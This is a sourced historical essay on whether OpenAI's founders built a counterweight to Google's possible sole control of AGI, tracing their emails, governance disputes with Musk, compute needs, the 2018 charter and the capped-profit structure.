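# Did OpenAI counterbalance concentrated control of AGI?

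## The fear that Google would own AGI, and the remedy OpenAI proposed, 2014–2016

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for its chatbot, ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and a handful of other researchers and engineers founded it as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in startups, and Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was a leading machine-learning researcher at Google. Among other things, the founders wanted to keep Google from becoming the only owner of artificial general intelligence.

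Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI later put a similar definition in its charter. In 2015 the founders used looser phrases, such as "human-level AI" and "general AI", and Altman often wrote of "superhuman machine intelligence", which is a higher standard. He thought it was probably decades away.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier developer is an organisation whose models are among the most capable in the world at a given time. A counterweight is a developer strong and independent enough to stop any one company or person from controlling AGI alone. This is roughly what OpenAI's founders hoped to build.

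### Why the first owner might keep its lead

In most industries, the first company to make a product can expect imitators within a year or two. The founders had a reason to think AGI might be different. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the first of two essays from early 2015, Altman argued that software able to improve itself could make progress look slow for a long time and then "all of a sudden go vertical". A system that is good at designing AI helps to design a better system, which is then even better at designing AI.

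If two laboratories are six months apart when the loop begins, and it runs at the pace of ordinary engineering, the slower one will have much the same technology half a year later. But if each round is faster than the last, the leader may be out of reach by then and could use its system to earn money, break into computers or hold back other projects. Altman did not spell out how a leader could use its system. He referred readers to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of such systems. He also allowed that progress might be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

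In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wrote that what happens with the first superhuman system "will be very important". He wanted regulators to require that this system detect others under development but do nothing about them. Such a rule would be needed only if the first system might otherwise be able to act against its rivals. Altman conceded that nobody knew how to build the rule in. He thought it possible that a lone inventor in a garage would build the first system, but more likely that a very smart group with a lot of resources would, probably with American companies involved in some way.

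At that stage, he wanted government to address the problem through a new agency, periodic demonstrations of companies' capabilities to regulators, and public money for groups that complied. In the essay, he did not mention building his own laboratory.

### Google's position after it bought DeepMind

Google fitted the description of a very smart group with a lot of resources. DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis had co-founded, was trying to design computers that could learn to think like humans. Hassabis had also contributed to Musk's worries. According to *The control key* (2023), the two met at a conference in 2012, and when Musk listed the catastrophes that a Mars colony might help humanity survive, Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence.

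Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind. It did not disclose the price, but *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of between $400 million and $500 million. The technology site Re/code described the deal as largely a purchase of talent and reported that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself (quoted in Payne, *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, 2014).

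The founders cared most about talent in these years. Google had plenty of both people and machines, but OpenAI's first plan was mostly to hire people. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that AI was still out of reach for lack of key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that large clusters of computers help but "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind, explaining in another email that researchers had learned to join hundreds of processors for a single experiment, so a laboratory with a large cluster could do things a small one could not. OpenAI (2024) later published both emails.

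In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft that Google had had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). He traced OpenAI's origin to a quarrel with Page in 2015. He told the jury that Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). Musk said OpenAI was meant to be the opposite of Google, "an open-source non-profit" (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

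Musk gave this testimony a decade after the events, while suing his former partners, and "all the talent" overstates the case. In November 2015 he mentioned Facebook's spending on AI alongside Google's, and a salary survey that Brockman sent him a few months later showed Facebook and Apple bidding for the same researchers. Google was in the strongest position, but it had several rich competitors.

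But the two sides in the trial hardly differed on Google's importance to Musk. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's real concern was winning the AI race with Google. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted this finding. The jury therefore never had to decide what the founders had promised one another.

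### The plan in the founders' own words

The founders' emails from the time are better evidence. The lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it made many of them public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order. The set is incomplete and partly redacted, and both sides had an interest in what was released, but the founders did not write the emails with a jury in mind.

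On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Under his proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like people at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

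Even if nobody can stop AI, as the argument claims, it does not follow that a new laboratory should try to build it first. Altman's essays had suggested another response, regulation, which he still favoured. In an email of 24 June he proposed delaying a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support it then.

The same June email contains the first proposal for governance. Altman wanted the laboratory to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", by which he meant a future with power spread among many people, which seemed safest to him. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The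 researchers would get shares in YC's companies, so that their financial gain would not depend on what they built. Altman thought that whoever ran the team probably should not sit on the governing board, though he later held both posts himself. Musk replied to the email, "Agree on all".

By 20 November, Altman planned a different five-member board: himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the three of them would elect by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk thought the laboratory should be independent of YC. He also doubted the structure more generally, and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it.

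The founders dropped the language about concentrated power while drafting the public announcement. In Musk's draft of 8 December, the aim was to spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated". An hour later, Altman sent back a version in which AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". In the announcement three days later, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but did not mention concentration or Google. This may be because Brockman, as he had told Musk in November, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and to talk about humanity winning rather than any particular company. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the day it came out, with AI to be as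 widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

In private, OpenAI's leaders still treated DeepMind as a rival. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked for a personal promise to ignore such offers. In February 2016 Musk put the chance that DeepMind would create what he called "a deep mind" within two or three years at probably above 10%, though perhaps not above 50%. A few days later, when Brockman asked how much to pay new recruits, Musk told him to go higher. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Nothing in the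 emails shows anyone at DeepMind holding such a view.

Musk stated OpenAI's purpose most plainly on 27 April 2016, in a reply he drafted for a *New York Times* columnist. He wrote that AI was a double-edged sword, that caution meant spreading its power widely so that it was "not controlled by any one company or person", and that OpenAI existed to do this. He told Altman (2016) much the same that September, in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, and added as a further reason that even a well-meaning owner of very powerful AI might have it stolen, for example by a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency.

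### Four remedies in one plan

These texts describe the same danger but propose at least four different remedies, which the founders seldom distinguished and which require quite different conditions to work.

The oldest idea, already present in Altman's first email, was to build a strong rival to Google. A rival needs researchers, money and compute on something like Google's scale, and it has to keep getting them year after year. The founders knew they were starting far behind, and Musk told the new staff on launch day that they were outmanned and outgunned "by a ridiculous margin". Musk also chose the funding figure in the announcement. Brockman's draft had mentioned $100 million, but Musk wanted $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. The announcement said that donors had committed $1 billion and that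 OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In a court filing a decade later, OpenAI (2025) said it had received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020.

The idea of a rival is also ambiguous. "Someone other than Google to do it first" describes a race with a winner. If the first AGI confers lasting power, a laboratory that beats Google to it becomes the sole owner instead, and the outcome depends on how that laboratory behaves. A counterweight in the sense of the April 2016 email has to stay close enough to the leader that neither gets sole control.

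OpenAI's nonprofit form was supposed to ensure that it would behave well if it owned AGI. A company with shareholders has a reason to keep its best technology to itself and sell access, whereas a laboratory with no duty to earn returns can give technology away, or withhold something dangerous, without investors losing money. This requires enough funding from donors who want nothing in return. The donors in the announcement were mostly wealthy individuals, but they included Amazon Web Services, which sells computing power and had an obvious interest in a customer that would need a lot of it. Its gift doesn't prove that it influenced OpenAI, but it does show that a laboratory without shareholders can still have to deal with companies that have their own interests.

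In its announcement, OpenAI also promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation was more guarded, saying that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Within weeks the founders were discussing whether openness was safe, and Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. When a fact-checker from *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, Brockman proposed to answer that it was giving away its research for now and might stop if a technology was dangerous, but would always give away the *benefits* of the research. Sharing research spreads control because others can build the technology themselves, whereas an organisation can share the benefits and still keep control of the technology.

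Even full publication is a limited remedy. If the most capable models need huge amounts of compute, the organisations best placed to use a published method are those that already own the machines, which in 2016 meant Google before anyone else. Sharing research can therefore make it harder to compete with Google, since its subsidiary DeepMind could read anything OpenAI published on the day it came out.

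The last idea was that AI systems could balance one another. *Wired*'s fact-checker had also asked whether putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection against a malicious one. Brockman drafted the answer that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers. Musk approved the wording.

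A balance of this kind requires more than any of the other ideas. The systems must be similar in strength, so no developer can pull far ahead. Different people must control them, because a million users who each rent a copy of one company's model still rely on that company, which can change the model or switch it off. Defence must also be about as easy as attack, or one bad actor could do great harm before the rest responded. The need for similar strength is hard to reconcile with the reasoning that started the project. When the founders explained the urgency, they relied on the idea that progress can "go vertical", in which case whoever reaches AGI first leaves the others behind and there is no balance. Their remedy relied on something closer to gradual progress, which makes a balance quite possible but also makes it matter much less who is first, and so weakens the case for racing Google.

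### A small board as the safeguard

Altman's plan left conflicts between its aims to a small group. Five people would decide how to use the first general AI whenever the right use was unclear, and those cases would probably be the important ones because nobody had handled such a technology before. Musk agreed to this arrangement in June 2015, but in September 2016 he defined the goal as a world in which "no one company or small set of individuals" controls advanced AI.

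The arrangement had some merit. If some AI is too dangerous to publish, somebody has to judge which, and a board with no financial stake is a more attractive judge than a group of shareholders. Altman's June list also included people from outside the project who were wealthy enough not to need anything from it. But a board restrains an organisation only if its members can refuse what the managers want and the managers cannot replace them. The November plan was weaker on both counts. It gave three of the five seats to people who were founding the laboratory, and those three would elect the other two, without the public having a say over any of the five.

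ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk, a fellow founder, that the structure then under negotiation gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

### Four questions for the record

Each of the four remedies can succeed or fail separately. OpenAI might match Google but come under one investor's control, or it might publish everything but fall so far behind that others can ignore it. Judging OpenAI as a counterweight therefore requires several measures, and the founders' reasoning provides them.

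1. How many independent developers work at the frontier? Both the rival and the balance among AI systems depend on this number. It should count owners rather than products, and it says little about OpenAI's own contribution until one asks which of those developers would have existed without it.

2. Whom does OpenAI depend on? A laboratory that cannot train its next model without one particular company's money or chips gives that company leverage, whatever its legal form. The nonprofit was meant to remove the pressure of investors, and dependence on a supplier can bring a similar pressure back.

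3. Who controls OpenAI itself? This covers who appoints the board, whether the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive in practice, and what legal duties bind them all. It matters more the further ahead OpenAI is, since the founders' fear was about any single owner and Google was only the likeliest one in 2015.

4. How widely does OpenAI share its technology? Following Brockman's distinction, published research and models that others can run for themselves belong in one column. Access to a service that OpenAI operates belongs in another, however cheap the service is and however many people use it.

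## Why the founders decided a nonprofit could not match Google, 2016–2018

Within nine months of its launch, OpenAI had to decide how far to depend on a large company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a draft agreement with Microsoft that Altman sent to Musk on 16 September 2016. OpenAI would pay $10 million for computing power with a list price of $60 million, provided over three years by Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

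In return, Microsoft wanted publicity and customers. OpenAI would try three Microsoft software products, suggest improvements and "evangelize" the products to other researchers. It would also promote Azure as its preferred public cloud. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would announce the partnership at a Microsoft conference.

Musk replied that the terms made him feel "nauseous". He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time, but without a contract, so that Microsoft "can turn us off at any time" and OpenAI could leave just as freely. Altman said that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion, and that the staff had wanted a firm agreement to be certain of having the machines. Four days later Musk's aide Sam Teller reported new terms. The deal was now for $50 million, the same amount as the discount in the first offer. OpenAI owed only a "good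 faith effort" at its own discretion, and either side could end the arrangement at any time. Musk accepted, as long as Microsoft did not use the deal in its marketing.

The new terms ended OpenAI's obligations, but it still needed Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft could now withdraw them at any time. In 2016 this seemed like a small risk because Sutskever still thought good ideas mattered more than large computing clusters.

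### The argument from compute

Sutskever explained why he had changed his mind in an email of 12 June 2017. A laboratory can use compute to run many experiments at once or to run one large experiment quickly, and he attributed 95% of progress to the second use. Until recently, researchers could not efficiently spread one experiment over many machines, so Google's huge clusters only let it run more experiments, and a university laboratory could still compete. Once researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing in AI training), they could run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine allowed in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

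He could see this in OpenAI's work on training a system to play Dota 2, a complex video game. Every experiment on the simple one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and experiments on the full five-against-five game would need to be at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

On 12 July, Sutskever added that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He attributed this to human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they simply use a bigger model. Hardware therefore limits what researchers can discover, because it determines how large a model they can train in about a week. Sutskever listed several missing ideas, such as how to make a system use what it knows about one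 thing to learn another, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments.

OpenAI later published this email, which also contains Sutskever's estimates of what the other laboratories had. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he asked for 5,000 as soon as possible.

| Laboratory | GPUs, by Sutskever's estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's 600 | Multiple of the 5,000 he wanted |
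|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory | about 100,000 | 167 | 20 |
| Facebook AI Research | 15,000–20,000 | 25–33 | 3–4 |
| DeepMind, for AlphaGo only | 5,000, rented from Google Brain | 8 | 1 |

These were a competitor's guesses, and the ratio of 167 to 1 probably overstates OpenAI's disadvantage. If progress depends on the largest single experiment, the relevant number is how many GPUs Google would give to one project, and Google had many teams to supply. DeepMind used 5,000 for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. With 5,000 of its own, OpenAI could have run one project on that scale but not several, and it would have fallen far behind if Google had concentrated its GPUs on a single model.

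The 5,000 GPUs were affordable, at no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and he believed that developers could eventually build AGI "with less than $10B in hardware". $10 billion is about 75 times all the donations that OpenAI received up to 2020. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year, far more than any of them thought the nonprofit could raise.

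Even $10 billion greatly underestimated what OpenAI would spend. Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from $30 million in 2017, according to a Bloomberg headline listed in *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. That is five times what Sutskever had thought AGI would need in total. In February 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026) gave a longer-term target of about $600 billion. A few months later, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's planned cloud spending hits $750 billion as computing efforts ramp up* (2026) put it at about $750 billion.

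The comparison is rough, because Sutskever was estimating the hardware for building AGI, whereas the later figures also cover running models for customers. The 5,000 GPUs would have drawn about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, at roughly 300 watts each. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company has already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts of American AI infrastructure by 2029. That target is more than 6,000 times the power the GPUs would have drawn.

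Sutskever was also too optimistic about dates, expecting robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. But his underestimate of the cost strengthens the case against relying on donations, because donors who were unlikely to provide $10 billion over several years were even less likely to provide $50 billion in one.

But Sutskever wanted to do more than catch up. In the same email he proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and he thought that exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a start-up making AI chips, would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. That access might have given OpenAI the kind of lead that its founders feared Google would have.

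### Musk's terms for a for-profit company

The founders soon began planning a company. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, about a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was right early on but might not be now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware business in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date. When OpenAI's system beat leading Dota players in one-on-one games on 11 August, Musk called the victory "the triggering event" for the next step.

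The founders agreed on forming a company but not on who would control it. Zilis wrote down Brockman and Sutskever's concerns on 28 August. The two could accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he gave the work enough time, which Zilis put at five to ten hours a week. After that, they wanted a guarantee that power would be spread. They would not negotiate over the principle that no one person should have absolute control of AGI. They also asked whether everyone else could together overrule Musk in an extreme case. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

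Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that the others proposed equal shares, perhaps with more for anyone who invested cash, and that Zilis recalled more than 20 versions of the plan. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which it published during the lawsuit, Musk's reasons were that he had suffered in the past from not having full control, that he deserved a majority, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

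Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. As the main investor, he would have the right to appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Investors and independent experts would join until the board had 12 members, or more likely 16, which would reduce his four seats to a third or a quarter of the votes. He called 25% the least influence he was comfortable with. He also wrote that if everyone else on such a board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

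The promised fall to 25% would have depended on Musk's continued consent. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block a candidate. Once Musk had filled his four seats, he could have kept his four-to-three majority by having two of his appointees refuse every newcomer. The same rule applied to removing directors, which would have protected his four. Musk may not have noticed this flaw, since he wrote the email late at night, said he was very tired and offered the plan only as roughly right.

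On 15 September, Musk had his wealth manager register a company for the plan, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's notes of a call that month, Musk described the goal as "essentially philanthropic" and said the nonprofit should continue in some form.

### Why Sutskever and Brockman refused

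On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they said they had been careless about what his control would mean for the world if they succeeded. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, yet he had insisted on becoming chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated that job. They expected he would choose to keep control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time.

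Sutskever and Brockman then applied Musk's argument about Google to Musk himself. OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk all feared DeepMind's Hassabis might create. They argued that building "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to" was therefore a bad idea, especially when other structures were possible. Musk had apparently said that the others' greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Their argument holds even if Musk had good intentions, because he would be free to change his mind.

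They also had doubts about Altman. They praised him as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk who had held his ground on control when they had not. But they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and the reasons he gave had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years affect their judgement.

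Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He wrote that they could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He told Zilis privately that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, and he took ten days away to think.

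In court, Musk said that his majority stake was meant to shrink quickly as new investors joined, and that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). He believed they really wanted to own as much of the company as possible themselves. He testified that he had no objection to a for-profit company that helped the nonprofit, but it "can't become the main thing" (Bloomberg, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*, 2026).

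Part of this complaint holds up. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment the day before they sent their email, and OpenAI concedes that they came close to accepting Musk's terms. Brockman's private notes from that November are more awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that "we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him. He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew the two men preferred a company, and that the two broke no promise because they never accepted Musk's later demand to commit to the nonprofit. That demand included two more board seats for Musk and an agreement not to quit for some time.

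Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk claimed to want control of OpenAI only in its early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman also said that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk answered that perhaps he should pass it to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, but Musk's own board plan supports Altman's main point, because it set no date by which Musk had to give up his majority.

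### The limits of relying on donors

The dispute showed that donors, too, can put pressure on an organisation, since the nonprofit had depended heavily on Musk, who wanted to run it. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said he had provided 70% of OpenAI's cash donations and had not expected to. Musk put his total contribution at $38 million, far below the $1 billion in the launch announcement. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk stopped quarterly donations of $5 million in the middle of the talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and operating costs.

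The founders disagreed about how much other donors would give. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a clear path only to tens of millions. Musk was more pessimistic. He told Brockman that he had tried hard to persuade Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office, and that several people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He said donors would "run to the hills" if they saw a request for $10 billion.

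Brockman estimated in November that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018. That is more than it received in donations from 2016 to 2020, although it had less reason to look for donors once it could take investors' money in 2019. The founders gave the nonprofit only a few more months to prove itself, and by January 2018 they were planning to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI's safety researchers had many concerns about the plan. According to OpenAI, Musk supported it at first, but on 31 January he rejected it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

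The founders were still far from settling the question. Brockman replied that evening that potential backers were willing to donate but much more eager to invest. But he also wanted OpenAI to "try our best to remain a non-profit", because he thought its moral standing was its biggest tool and its duty should be to humanity.

### Karpathy's argument and the Tesla proposal

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired to work on AI at Tesla, thought that the existing strategy might be helping Google. On 31 January he sent Musk figures from a leading machine-learning conference, to which Google had submitted 83 papers and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman objected that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers, so the count was a poor measure of the quality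 of its work.

Karpathy made a stronger argument later that night. He suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient, because the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. An open laboratory without scale "might in fact be making things worse", he wrote, because Google could copy its advances almost immediately and get more out of them. Google could also easily afford to compete. Karpathy guessed that DeepMind cost about $500 million a year, or 2.5% of the roughly $20 billion profit that its parent company, Alphabet, made in 2016.

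OpenAI already had an example of such copying. In July 2017 Sutskever had reported, apparently with pride, that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. But publication does not always favour the largest company, because smaller laboratories can copy Google too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. Karpathy's argument is strongest when competitors know the same methods and differ mainly in how much compute they can buy.

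He considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but feared that building a product would take researchers away from their work and that investors would push it in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish a fully self-driving car in two or three years, and profits from car sales would pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right". Even with Tesla's money, Musk thought the chance of "being a counterweight to Google" was small, though not zero.

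Musk had been making this case since the autumn. By OpenAI's account, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, about twice Karpathy's estimate for DeepMind, which would then rise exponentially. Because Musk ran Tesla, the money would have come with the same problem of control that had ended the earlier talks. Sutskever and Brockman had already pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. In their notes from November, they wrote that they would prefer a for-profit company of their own but would choose the nonprofit over Tesla. The rest of the staff did not want to work at Tesla either. The plan also relied on Tesla solving self-driving by about 2021, which it did not do.

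Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. At a farewell meeting he told the staff to pursue their own way of raising billions a year, and said that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. He didn't expect them to succeed. That December, he wrote that without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. By then Altman had spent months on a plan for investments with capped returns, which he had first described to Zilis in March. OpenAI had also been relying on Google, the company it was meant to counterbalance, for some of its computing, and Altman was working on a deal to move that computing "from Google to Microsoft".

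### The charter of April 2018

With Musk gone from the board and outside investment expected, OpenAI wrote a charter of principles that were supposed to bind it. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018, a week before he planned to publish it, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. The draft defined OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, whether OpenAI built it or helped others to do so. In it, OpenAI also warned that it would need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

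The draft explicitly addressed concentrated power, which the founders had left out of the launch announcement. OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". This commitment covered how people use AI, but the draft set no limit on how much of OpenAI one person or company could own or control, even though the founders had refused to give Musk absolute control six months earlier. OpenAI also did not define "unduly" or name anyone outside the organisation who could enforce the promise.

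They also tried to limit the race they had joined, to avoid leaving too little time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

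This promise is hard to reconcile with being a counterweight. If OpenAI kept it, the frontier would have one fewer independent developer, and the leader would gain OpenAI's researchers and possibly its compute just before reaching AGI. That might still be the safer choice if the leader was trustworthy, but OpenAI would decide who qualified. The promise did not require OpenAI to stop competing with a leader it distrusted, and Sutskever and Brockman had written the previous September that they feared a dictatorship under the head of DeepMind.

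## The capped-profit company and its dependence on Microsoft, 2018–2023

In March 2018, a month after Musk left the board, Altman was looking for a way to raise money from large companies while limiting their profits from AGI. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Zilis told Musk that four or five interested corporations could invest and receive at most 50 times their money "if OpenAI does get to some semblance of money-making AGI". She added that they seemed willing "just for access reasons".

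A profit cap matters very little to an investor that mainly wants early use of a technology, or wants its developer as a customer, because it can get both without profiting from its shares.

By April, Altman expected the first money to come mostly from Hoffman. Later that year he had dinner with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a "capped profit" company. Scott testified at trial in 2026 that he had never seen such a structure and found it "surprising and interesting", according to the technology site GeekWire.

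On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had led the first round, and Altman wrote that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". He was already discussing "a multi-billion dollar investment" with a backer he did not name.

### The rules of the new company

OpenAI (2019) announced the company, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP, on 11 March. The nonprofit ran the business as the general partner, and the investors and employees held a share of the profits as limited partners. Most of OpenAI's staff now worked for the company, which had about 100 employees.

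The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the company's main legal duty was to carry out the charter. Investors and employees signed agreements that this duty came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as whether to pay investors.

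Each investor negotiated a cap on its return in advance. The cap was 100 times the investment in the first round, and OpenAI expected to negotiate lower caps later as it made progress. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

On paper, these rules addressed the objection Sutskever and Brockman raised against Musk in 2017, since nobody could come to own AGI just by paying for most of it. But the rules did not prevent overlapping interests. Hoffman sat on the nonprofit's board while his charitable foundation was an investor, and he was also a director of Microsoft.

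In the draft that Musk saw, OpenAI was also open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" before it had built AGI. It removed that phrase before publication. In the published version, OpenAI didn't mention licensing and said it planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It gave Microsoft a commercial licence four months after publication.

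### When the cap would take effect

In TechCrunch's example of the cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get only what came after that. How much OpenAI had to earn before the investor reached the cap depends on the investor's share of profits. In the table, the $10 million buys 1% of all profits, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Total profits paid out | A 1% share | What the investor keeps | What passes to the nonprofit |
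|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap makes no difference to this investor until OpenAI has paid out $100 billion. Under the 50-times cap of March 2018, the threshold would have been $50 billion. An investment has to grow by about 58% a year to multiply by 100 in ten years.

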